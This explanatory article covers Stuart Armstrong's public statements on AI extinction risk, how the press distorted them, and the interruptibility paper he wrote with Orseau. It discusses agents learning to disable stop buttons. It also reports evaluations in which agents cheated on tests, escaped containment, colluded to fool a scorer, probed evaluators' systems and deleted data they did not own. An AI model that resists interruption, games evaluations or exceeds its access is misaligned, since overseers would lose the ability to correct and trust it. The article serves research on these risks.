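# Stuart Armstrong's public interviews and media appearances on AI risk

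## Who Stuart Armstrong is and where he spoke about AI risk

Stuart Armstrong is a Canadian-born mathematician who spent about a decade at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he studied threats to human survival, particularly from artificial intelligence (AI). In 2022 he co-founded Aligned AI, a company that develops methods for keeping AI systems acting as people intend. From 2013 onwards he also explained the danger to people outside the field in magazines and newspapers, on stage and on podcasts. Much of what the public read of his views came from reporters, and some came from writers who relied only on other reporters' articles.

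Stuart Armstrong was born in St Jerome, Quebec, in 1979, according to *Stuart Armstrong*, the page for a podcast interview (Danaylov, 2014). His Oxford doctorate was in parabolic geometry, a branch of pure mathematics that deals with curved spaces and their symmetries. In it he calculated holonomy, which is roughly how far a direction has turned after being carried round a closed loop. He then moved into computational biochemistry and designed fast ways to compare molecules by computer, to help researchers narrow down candidate medicines. In an interview for The Next Web's *Artificial Intelligence could kill us all* (2014), he likened his later work on AI to programming, because it meant breaking every idea down into terms simple enough to put into a computer.

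Armstrong held a James Martin research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied the long-term prospects of civilisation and the disasters that might end it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, according to the *Aeon* essay *Omens* (Andersen, 2013). It closed on 16 April 2024, when a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025). Armstrong's subjects included decision theory, the reliability of predictions about AI, and how a civilisation might spread between galaxies. In 2014 he published *Smarter Than Us*, a short book on machine intelligence for general readers.

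Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, grew out of one of his talks. His co-founder, Rebecca Gorman, told Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, that she was living in San Francisco when she heard him argue that an AI will misjudge what people want if it has only their behaviour as evidence. Armstrong became chief technology officer. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup*, reported that private investors had put in $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million. The two articles appeared in *Fortune* seven weeks apart and give different ages for the company, one year and two. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies and has Armstrong as a mentor, dates the founding to 2022.

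### The terms he used

In *Existential risks and extreme opportunities*, the abstract of a 2015 talk, Armstrong defines an existential risk roughly as one that threatens the survival of the human species or could drastically curtail its potential. The second half of the definition includes disasters that people would survive but never recover from.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, so a program that only plays chess or steers a car does not qualify. In his earlier interviews, Armstrong often said just "AI" when he meant AGI, which can easily confuse present-day readers. For example, he wrote in *Will Artificial Intelligence Destroy Humanity?* (Armstrong, 2015) that "we have never built AI", although companies were already selling plenty of software under that name. Superintelligence means an AI far better than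 people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Armstrong counted social and political skill among those tasks because he thought a machine that could out-argue and out-charm people was more worrying than a physically strong one.

Value specification is the problem of stating what people want in a form that leads a powerful machine to act well. Most people could say something sensible about what makes a good life, but few could describe it precisely enough that a machine following the description literally would do no harm.

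One candidate for the form is a utility function, a rule *u* that gives every possible outcome a number. The agent prefers outcome A to outcome B exactly when *u*(A) is larger than *u*(B). When it is unsure what its actions will lead to, it scores each action by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. A 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, and otherwise 0, scores 5, so the agent would choose a certain outcome worth 6 instead.

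Reinforcement learning is a way to train an agent rather than to specify its goal. The agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after some of them, and learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. Its designers have to hope that the reward reflects what they wanted.

### Appearances from 2013 to 2023

Andersen's essay, *Omens*, is the earliest of the well-known pieces. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Appearances* (2013), a record of media work, lists the interview under February 2013. Andersen quotes Armstrong only once, in three sentences about the small gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees, though readers can easily credit him with more. The long passages about an "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions, combine remarks by Daniel Dewey, another research fellow at the institute, with Andersen's own narration.

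Dewey imagined engineers who train the Oracle by reinforcement learning, pressing a button whenever it solves a problem. A system that wanted as many presses as possible over the whole future would answer well at first and earn people's trust. Once it could build its own machines, it would secure the button against anyone who might interfere. The blog kottke.org, in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, picked out the Oracle passage as the most harrowing part of the essay. Those who know Armstrong's research have a further reason to confuse the two men, because he had studied oracles himself, as he mentioned in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

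Later in 2013 he spoke about the institute's research at a summer school on the ethics of technology, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Dr. Stuart Armstrong's "A little talk about the Future"* (2013). Popular coverage picked up the following spring, and The Next Web published its long interview on 8 March 2014. Metro US's short question-and-answer piece, *Will the rise of artificial intelligence mean the end of civilization?*, is undated, but the interviewer refers to the film *Transcendence* as coming soon, so it must predate the film's release that April. On 27 May Danaylov, who had already shared a panel with Armstrong, released an hour-long conversation with him on the podcast *Singularity 1 on 1*.

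In June 2015 Armstrong took part in a debate on AI in London organised by the technology research firm Gartner, and TimesLIVE's *'Machines will take over and destroy us'* (2015) reported his remarks on 29 June. On 2 October, General Electric's online magazine *GE Reports* published his essay on whether AI would destroy humanity. On 21 November he gave a talk in Cyprus at TEDxUniversityofNicosia (2015), a local event run under the TED name. Headlines seldom mentioned the positive half of his message, but the title of this talk paired "extreme opportunities" with existential risks, and its abstract ends with the health, wealth and happiness that people could expect if they solved the problem.

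His widest coverage came in 2016, when he and a researcher at the AI company DeepMind published a paper on interrupting learning machines, and reporters called the idea a "kill switch". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre based in Cambridge, says over 100 media articles covered it. The same sentence appears in the introduction to the Future of Life Institute podcast and in a University of Oxford notice for one of his talks, so the figure is probably a single count that others copied from his standard biography.

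After that he spoke mostly to specialists. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, released a podcast episode on 17 September 2019 about his plan for working out a person's preferences. AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, released *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* on 3 September 2022, about how an AI might extend a concept to unfamiliar situations. The *Fortune* articles of August and September 2023 are about his company.

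There are few interviews or appearances from 2024 to 2026. The closest is "Why AI's Fail", an undated recorded talk for the Foresight Institute that must have been given after Aligned AI was founded. In it Armstrong set out to explain why language models combine impressive abilities with what the summary calls "astounding examples of stupidity", and whether that would soon change. The Foresight Institute's *Iterate The Game*, a recording with the economist Robin Hanson, also introduces him as Aligned AI's co-founder. Neither recording is evidence of what he thought in a particular year, which matters because AI has changed a great deal since 2022.

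### How far to trust each kind of source

The essay and the two podcast transcripts are the best evidence of his views. He wrote the essay himself, and the transcripts include qualifications that a news story tends to drop. On AXRP, for example, he introduced one claim as "my strong belief at the moment" and added that he had not proved it. But the transcripts also include mistakes he made while speaking. Early in the AXRP interview, he gave Maxwell's equations, the classical laws of electricity and magnetism, as an example of physics that relativity had overturned. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that those equations already yield a constant speed of light, and Armstrong switched to another example. The transcripts therefore deserve somewhat less weight than writing he had time to revise.

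Print interviews contain long stretches of Armstrong's own words, but an editor has chosen which. The Next Web marked its cuts with ellipses and filled gaps in brackets. Metro's answers are a few tidy sentences each, with no sign of a cut. In the introduction, Metro's reporter called superior intelligence "the greatest threat", which is much more alarmed than Armstrong's own view. He told Metro US that he was not saying the sky was about to fall. Titles need the same caution, even when the outlet is friendly. Danaylov's favourite line was that, barring existential disaster, "the future is probably going to be wonderful", but the episode's title omits "probably".

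Readers of event reports depend on the reporter to choose the quotations and supply their context. TimesLIVE quoted Armstrong as saying that people were "almost at the point" of creating an AI as intelligent as themselves. Three months later he wrote in *GE Reports* that nobody had even a theoretical model of how to build one, and the year before he had told The Next Web that it might take centuries. He may have spoken loosely at the event, or the report may have left out a qualification. Either way, the remark is poor evidence of what he expected. Kahn's article has a different problem, because Kahn paraphrased Armstrong throughout and was writing about a product that Armstrong's company hoped to sell.

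Rewrites, in which one outlet works from another's story, come last because they add nothing from Armstrong to the earlier story and usually lose something. HuffPost UK's *Artificial Intelligence Poses 'Extinction Risk' To Humanity Says Oxford University's Stuart Armstrong* reworked the Next Web interview. HotHardware's *Oxford Professor Says Future AI Could Enslave Humans* reworked a *Telegraph* report of the same remarks TimesLIVE had carried.

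| Outlet | Description of Armstrong | Claim in the headline | His own quoted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | "a philosopher and Research Fellow" | AI "could kill us all" | an extinction risk "if it were to go bad" |
| HuffPost UK | "an Oxford University professor" | Computers "could enslave humanity" or kill it | the same |
| TimesLIVE | "An Oxford academic" | "Machines will take over and destroy us" | "There is a risk" |
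| HotHardware | "Oxford Professor" | AI "could enslave humans" | the same |

HuffPost UK rewrote Armstrong's interview with The Next Web and added the claim about enslavement, which nobody mentions in the interview. It attributed that claim to "Oxford University" as a whole. It also repeated his story of an anti-virus program that kills everyone in order to stop viruses, but left out his next remark, that this was "sort of a silly example". It did keep his point that nearly everything about AI was uncertain, and it directed readers to the full interview. It made him sound more reassuring than he was by stating that "we're nowhere near it". Armstrong had said that AI would probably not arrive soon but that he could not rule out five years.

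News reports also altered Armstrong's Gartner remarks. TimesLIVE put its headline in quotation marks, but the sentence doesn't appear among the words it attributes to him. The article also says he "has predicted" a takeover, while in the quotations he describes a risk. HotHardware went further, opening with the claim that, according to Armstrong, people were "precariously close" to creating computers that "will ultimately wipe out mankind". It also presented his contribution to a public debate as something he "told The Telegraph". The quotations themselves differ, with machines becoming "smarter" in one version and "smarter than humans" in the other.

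Armstrong objected to this sort of treatment in the *GE Reports* essay, though he named no outlet. He wrote that people expect a firm verdict on AI and push even those with a nuanced position to one side, so that "There might be some risk from AI" becomes "AI will certainly kill us." He thought certainty was unjustified in either direction. The complaint is fair, but his own examples had made such headlines easier to write. He had explained a problem of definition by describing the whole human race sealed in concrete bunkers, an image the press was likely to put ahead of the problem itself.

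## Why he said advanced AI could cause human extinction

Armstrong told The Next Web that AIs could become very intelligent and therefore very powerful, and that it is extremely hard to give such a powerful being motivations that lead to a safe outcome. His argument depends on both claims, because people could switch off a weak machine with bad goals, and a powerful machine with good goals would be a great benefit.

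### How intelligence could become power

In *Omens*, Armstrong called the difference in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "tiny", yet there were 7 billion humans, while chimpanzees had "a permanent place on the endangered species list". He concluded that a fairly small advantage in intelligence can compound quickly and become decisive. TimesLIVE quoted a shorter version of the argument from his 2015 London appearance. He said humans steer the future because "we're the smartest", so smarter machines would steer it instead.

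One objection to the chimpanzee comparison is that no human is clever enough to dominate alone. People dominate because each generation inherits tools, language and knowledge from the last, and because they cooperate in large numbers. Andersen comes close to this view in his narration in *Omens*, writing that early humans learned to shape rocks into tools and sounds into symbols, used the symbols to share their thoughts, and then conquered the Earth. If human dominance came mostly from culture, the comparison doesn't show that a slightly smarter individual would soon become powerful.

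In his *GE Reports* essay, Armstrong attributed humanity's position to intelligence, "including our social capacity, which is also a form of intelligence". This answers the objection partly by definition, and it doesn't explain the speed of humanity's rise, since humans had social capacity for a very long time before they dominated the planet. He gave a better answer in the same paragraph, which is that AIs might be copied at will, run faster than people, improve their own algorithms and connect directly to existing computer systems. Copying supports his argument better than the comparison with chimpanzees does, because AIs could start from what humans have written down and pass on whatever they learned to every copy, without waiting generations for a culture to accumulate.

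In an interview with The Next Web, Armstrong described copying one AI of human-level intelligence 100 times, training each copy in a different profession, and then copying each of those 100 times. This would produce 10,000 highly trained workers in 100 professions, "maybe in the course of a week". He expected near-total unemployment to be the first effect, and he had found that audiences took this more seriously than extinction. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) had cited a similar scenario that the economist Robin Hanson published in 1994. Hanson also required that the AI be cheap to run, a condition missing from the interview. Otherwise, 10,000 copies could cost more than the people they replaced.

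Armstrong told readers to forget about the Terminator, whose robots he called "basically just armoured bears". He was more afraid of a machine charming enough to walk into a bar and leave with everyone there, or one that became better than people at politics, economics and research.

A recent incident shows that AI agents can coordinate in large numbers without permission. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. They were far from taking over an economy, but AI's ability to organise was an important part of what worried Armstrong.

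Armstrong also argued that AI differs from other disasters because it would leave no survivors. He told The Next Web that nuclear war would directly kill a relatively small proportion of people. Fallout and nuclear winter might raise the toll to 90% or 95%, or 99% in extreme scenarios. But if an AI "went bad" and killed 95%, he said, the other 5% "would be extinguished soon after". He was less precise with Metro US, where he said that nuclear war, epidemics and supervolcanoes could "really easily" kill 95%.

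*Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, supports Armstrong's view that killing everyone would be difficult. A catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the many environments they live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to be unable to learn about the threat and respond adequately. An intelligent machine, unlike an epidemic, could search for survivors and anticipate their plans. Armstrong didn't explain to either outlet why a machine would pursue survivors who could no longer interfere with it. His conclusion is strongest for an AI that achieves its goal best with no people, or one that uses up the resources people need to live.

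### Why a harmless goal could end in disaster

Armstrong's email filter, whose goal is to stop viruses from arriving by email, is an example of the first kind. If its utility function is minus the number of viruses that get through, a very good filter that misses three viruses a year scores −3. A superintelligent filter that kills everyone and shuts down every computer scores 0, the highest possible score, because nobody is left to send an email. The function assigns no value to people, so their deaths don't lower its score. An ordinary filter has the same flaw in its goal, but it is harmless because it can only sort email.

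Armstrong argued that a rule against killing humans would not make advanced AI safe. Programmers would first have to define "human", "life" and "death", which is harder than it sounds. Even if they succeeded, he said, the machine would seal everyone in concrete bunkers 10 km underground, on feeding drips, because "any other action would result in a less ideal outcome", since someone in a bunker is less likely to have an accident than someone walking around outside.

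This example has a gap because Armstrong moved from a rule to a goal without saying so. A machine whose only rule is not to kill people can obey by doing nothing. The bunkers follow only if the programmers instead give it a goal, such as minimizing deaths. Armstrong also concluded more generally that programmers would need to describe a good life for humans, or what the machine may and may not interfere with, in a form a computer can use. That conclusion doesn't depend on this gap being filled. He later worked on how a machine might learn such a description from people's preferences.

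By 2015 his examples were shorter and more lurid. TimesLIVE reported his warnings that a computer might interpret "prevent human suffering" as "kill all humans", and might carry out an instruction to keep humans safe and happy by entombing everyone "in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Heroin had already appeared in *Omens*, but in Andersen's narration rather than in Armstrong's own words. Armstrong put the problem most plainly in the TimesLIVE article when he said that an AI will obey the controls people give it, but that those "may not be the controls that were meant".

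### Whether language models have answered the argument

Today's language models rarely misread instructions in this way. A chatbot asked how to keep someone safe and happy doesn't suggest putting them in a coffin. Barnett (2023) developed this into a general objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. He was responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned about superintelligence, but his objection applies equally to Armstrong's examples. Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could usually distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that people could ask it for its judgement. He took this as evidence that value specification was easier than MIRI had suggested. He also stressed that GPT-4 generally did what users intended, as well as understanding what they meant.

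Many readers took Barnett to mean that earlier writers had expected a superintelligence not to understand human values. He denied this and restated the point a year later. He wrote that people theorising about AI safety around 2015 commonly imagined that designers would give an AI a specific goal, which it would then follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually don't behave like that.

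MIRI's defenders replied that a superintelligence would understand human values perfectly well, and that the hard part had always been making it care about them. MIRI had illustrated the difference in 2017 with an analogy from evolution: people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but learning this doesn't make them reject contraception. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 might not care about human values, but he maintained that MIRI had also presented specifying those values as a serious difficulty, and his quotations support him. Another reply, which nobody can test on present models, is that a description of human values good enough for a chatbot might still fail if a far more powerful machine searched for the most extreme way to satisfy it.

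Doubts about the classic arguments for AI risk also came from Armstrong's own institute. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes Garfinkel, a research fellow there, as supporting more work on AI safety but thinking these arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers they had influenced.

Armstrong's examples are open to Barnett's objection because he presented them largely as failures of interpretation. He told The Next Web that a copied human brain would be safer in one respect, because it wouldn't misinterpret "keep humans safe" as "something pathological". Language models have made that mistake much less likely, but they haven't removed the difference between knowing what someone wants and doing it, which researchers can now measure.

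Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so the margins are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, had a rate of 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This resembles the email filter on a very small scale, because the agent completed its task by harming something its instructions didn't cover.

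The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in cybersecurity tests, where models had to find a hidden string of characters without breaking the rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. A setup mistake made one test impossible to solve, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Some models explicitly considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Others described their cheating as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding, and AISI doesn't assume that cheating implies intent to deceive. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun for a 2026 risk report, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions.

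These findings support the claim that it is hard to make a capable machine reliably pursue what people want. They are much weaker evidence that AI could cause extinction, since cheating on a task is very different from killing everyone to complete it. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% also suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks training methods matter considerably. A low score would probably not have reassured Armstrong much, though. According to TimesLIVE, he warned that a dangerous AI would appear helpful until it could take over.

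### How likely he thought a disaster was

Armstrong told Metro US that the danger was worth addressing "if there's a 10 percent or a 1 percent chance" of a "disastrous outcome", and that he couldn't say the chance was below 1%. He gave no date. In the *GE Reports* essay, he wrote that it would be absurd to put the probability of AI being a danger to humanity above 90%, and equally absurd to put the probability of "a serious threat" below 10%. A serious threat might not kill everyone, so the 10% isn't an estimate of extinction and doesn't contradict what he told Metro.

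The essay also miscalculates the expected deaths from a 0.001% chance of human extinction as 700,000. With 7 billion people, the correct figure is 7,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 70,000. A few lines later, the essay says that people who claim only a 0.001 probability of being wrong are wrong about 15% of the time. But 0.001 is 0.1%, a hundred times larger than 0.001%, so the comparison is less direct than it looks. Neither error weakens the argument much, because 70,000 expected deaths would still justify a great deal of effort.

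These figures reflect his view that uncertainty is not reassuring. He told The Next Web that not knowing much about AI "is not at all the same thing" as knowing that it is safe. People who think disaster is almost impossible or almost certain should move their estimates away from those extremes once they admit they might be wrong, which is why he rejected figures near both ends of the scale. In *How We’re Predicting AI*, a conference talk that shares its title with his paper, Armstrong (2012) also said that AGI programmers should be able to show "moderate skeptics" that their design was safe, and asked why they were going ahead if they couldn't.

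In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object that such numbers have no sound basis. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small impacts. Extinction by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory to draw on, so any figure is a guess. They point to a forecasting tournament in late 2022 in which the median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

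One of their thought experiments applies to Armstrong's refusal to go below 1%. It compares a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is identical except for never giving a figure under 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the first forecaster had a 95% chance of having the better score, so a track record will not show whether 1% is far too high.

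Armstrong agreed with much of this, having argued for years that predictions about AI lacked both past examples and a good theory. His argument works well against anyone who is confident that AI is safe, but ignorance alone doesn't justify setting the lowest reasonable figure at 10% rather than 1% or 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor, for their part, were writing about government policy and did not object to forecasts in academic research or private decisions. Their objection also applies to very low estimates as much as to high ones, and governments still have to decide what to do.

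### When he thought it might happen

Armstrong's remarks about timing came from his research on other people's predictions. For their 2012 paper, he and Kaj Sotala took 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s, and assigned a single date to each. The dates varied widely, but many were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of a pattern that people in the field often joke about, in which predictors expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths. They also concluded that experts predicted no differently from anyone else.

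Armstrong's claim that experts and non-experts were guessing alike was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that a spreadsheet column recording how each prediction was made had been misread as a record of who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong compared the groups again, he found clear differences: 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. The data were sparse, but they removed the support for his claim. The broader finding, that predictions were scattered and overconfident, doesn't depend on the misread column.

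In the talk, Armstrong said he expected predictions about AGI to be poor. Experts do well when they get feedback and can break a problem into parts, but people predicting AGI had no feedback and seldom tried to break the problem down. He also distinguished "grind", which takes a predictable amount of work, from "insight", which nobody can schedule. He argued that making the next Hollywood blockbuster and building faster computers were both grind, but that turning those computers into AGI would take insight.

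| Date | Source | What he said | Dates this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Armstrong, conference talk | AGI in 5 to 100 years, with 80% confidence | 2017 to 2112 |
| March 2014 | The Next Web | AGI perhaps not for centuries, perhaps in five years | 2019 to after 2200 |
| Early 2014 | Metro US | Brain emulation, if possible, from 2070 | 2040 to 2110, the range of predictions he gave |
| June 2015 | TimesLIVE | "Almost at the point" of AI as intelligent as humans | Very soon |
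| October 2015 | Armstrong, *GE Reports* essay | No theoretical model of how to build AI | None |

The June 2015 remark differs from the others and fits badly with the rest of the TimesLIVE article, which says his alarming vision could happen "as soon as the next few decades".

He was more confident about whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running a copy of it on a computer. He thought it would mostly take hard work, because researchers knew what they were trying to copy. Contrary to what this suggested, AI that learns from data has so far advanced much faster than brain emulation. Armstrong had allowed for this, although he thought it unlikely to happen soon. He told The Next Web that someone might find a fairly neat algorithm, feed it a lot of data and discover that it generalised well, "and – poof – you have it very rapidly". This is a reasonable description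 of how language models developed.

His 2012 range may already have proved right, depending on what counts as AGI. Barnett regarded language models as general AIs by 2024, which would put AGI's arrival no more than 12 years after the talk. The question is harder to settle under the stricter definition, which requires an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work.

Armstrong's example of an unpredictable insight was a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers. In 2012 he asked whether anyone in the audience could guess when someone would solve it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned the announcement of a proof produced with Anthropic's model Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

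## The 2016 paper that the press called a kill switch

In 2016 Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, examined one way that the obvious answer to Armstrong's runaway email filter, switching it off, could fail. People may have to stop a learning agent many times to correct it, and the agent may learn from the stops as well as from the task. Their paper *Safely Interruptible Agents* shows which of two standard learning methods has this flaw and how to repair it.

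### How a robot could learn to avoid interruptions

The paper's example is a warehouse robot that can stay indoors and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which is more important and has a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. Counting only these rewards, a trip outside is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting. The robot therefore has a reason to stay indoors, even though its designers set the rewards correctly and wanted it to go outside.

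This robot only avoids the rain, but a more capable agent could learn to avoid the interruptions themselves, "for example by disabling the red button". An agent could also learn to seek interruptions. In its statement on the paper, the Future of Humanity Institute gave the example of a Mars rover being trained on Earth, where engineers shut it down and return it to its starting point whenever it strays out of bounds. A rover that came to rely on this would be in trouble on Mars, where nobody could fetch it.

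Armstrong said in the same statement that ideas such as deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data "change the behaviour of the agent in unfortunate ways". *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a technical post, describes an agent whose first action can lead to a good outcome or to a state where an operator always interrupts. If every interrupted episode is deleted, only the good outcomes remain. The agent then overrates that action, chooses it more often and is interrupted more than before.

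### Treating an interruption as the agent's own action

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, instead of as something that happens in its environment. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Besides its ordinary policy, the agent has an interruption policy, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff", and a formula mixes the two:

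probability of an action = *θI* × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − *θI*) × (its probability under the ordinary policy)

*I* is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the situation. It might be 1 when an operator has sent the stop signal and 0 otherwise. The other number, *θ* (theta), limits how reliably the agent complies. If *I* is 1 and *θ* is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy 90% of the time and its ordinary policy the other 10%.

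The agent's record then looks as if it had chosen to stop. This solves only half of the problem, because some agents would still learn that stopping brings little reward and avoid the places where they are stopped. Orseau and Armstrong therefore defined safe interruptibility by what the agent eventually learns. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, *θ* can be raised towards 1 while the agent's ordinary policy still becomes as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. As MIRI put it in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), the agent should act "just as though it will never experience any further interruptions".

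### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate for the state and action just used part of the way towards a new estimate.

Q-learning: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

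Sarsa: *Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

The learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves, *r* is the immediate reward, and the discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less. The rules differ only in how they treat the next action, *a′*, in the next state, *s′*. Q-learning uses the action with the highest value, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. Researchers call Q-learning "off-policy" because it can learn the best policy while following another one. Sarsa is "on-policy" because it learns the value of the policy it is following, including the effect of any interruptions.

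To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose *γ* is 0.9, *α* is 0.5, the immediate reward is 0 and the current estimate is 9. In the next state, continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and an operator forces the agent to stop.

| Algorithm | Next action in the update | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Carrying on, the best available | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) | 9 |
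| Sarsa | Stopping, the one the operator forced | 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0) | 4.5 |

A second interruption would lower Sarsa's estimate to 2.25. If another action were worth 6, the Sarsa agent would already prefer it after the first interruption, but the Q-learning agent would not.

Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa with a small change. Their version, Safe-Sarsa, updates its estimate using a next action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy, even when an operator has forced a different one. In the illustration, that action would usually be to carry on, so the estimate would stay at 9.

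Orseau and Armstrong proved that ordinary Sarsa fails with an example that has only two states. In the first state, the agent can collect 0.9 and stay, or collect 1 and move to the second. There it can collect 1 again, unless an interruption forces it to take 0. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, the best plan involves moving and is worth 2, while staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays forever in the first state, where nobody can interrupt it.

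### What the proofs require

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible under several conditions. The world must have finitely many states, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and rewards must stay within fixed limits. The learning rate must shrink at a suitable speed, which rules out the constant 0.5 in the illustration. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, while relying more and more on what it has learned.

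The agent has to keep trying every action, which conflicts with the purpose of a stop button. If it always obeyed, it would never learn what its other actions do in the states where operators interrupt it. In the proofs, *θ* can therefore approach 1 but not reach it. One schedule that meets the conditions is *θ* = 1 − 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to a state. After 100 visits the agent could still ignore 10% of stop signals there, and after 10,000 visits, 1%. Engineers can avoid the conflict by finishing the training before they add interruptions, but not if the agent keeps learning while in use.

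A reader raised this problem in the comments on a LessWrong post, also titled *Safely Interruptible Agents*, and concluded that "you can't trust the interruption switch as a failsafe mechanism". Elsewhere in the thread, a commenter who was evidently one of the paper's authors acknowledged the difficulty: "We're working on the theta problem at the moment."

The most ambitious proof concerns an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. The agent is uncomputable, so no real computer could run it. It works through a list of possible worlds, acts on the first one that fits everything it has observed, and sometimes explores at random. Orseau and Armstrong showed that, with small changes, this agent is safely interruptible in the weaker sense that its shortfall from the best policy, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. They set *θ* to 1 − 1/log(*t*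 + 1), where *t* is the number of steps so far. With natural logarithms, the agent could still ignore about 7% of stop signals after a million steps, and reducing that to 1% would take roughly 10⁴³ steps. The proof shows that great learning ability doesn't by itself rule out safe interruptibility, but it gives engineers no usable guarantee.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also identifies two gaps. The first is that some algorithms, such as policy search, may not be easy to make safely interruptible. Policy-search methods adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of building a table of values, and developers now use methods of this family to train language models. The second is that an agent should prepare for some interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night, but an agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again would make no preparations.

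### What reporters made of it

The phrase "kill switch" doesn't appear in the paper, which is about temporary interruptions that don't stop an agent from learning. Orseau and Armstrong did use the phrase "big red button" in the first lines of the abstract. Both phrases became common in the press coverage.

The headline of HotHardware's *Google's DeepMind Is Developing An AI Kill Switch* went on to say that the switch would "Prevent A Skynet Apocalypse", a reference to the *Terminator* machines that Armstrong had told people to forget. Newsweek wrote that the methods "could one day save the world, or at least humanity". According to ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful*, the button was meant to stop any AI "from becoming intelligent enough to rule over the human race". The paper's methods don't limit an agent's intelligence. The paper also assumes that the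 designers have given the agent the right rewards, whereas Armstrong's own warnings were mostly about what happens when they haven't.

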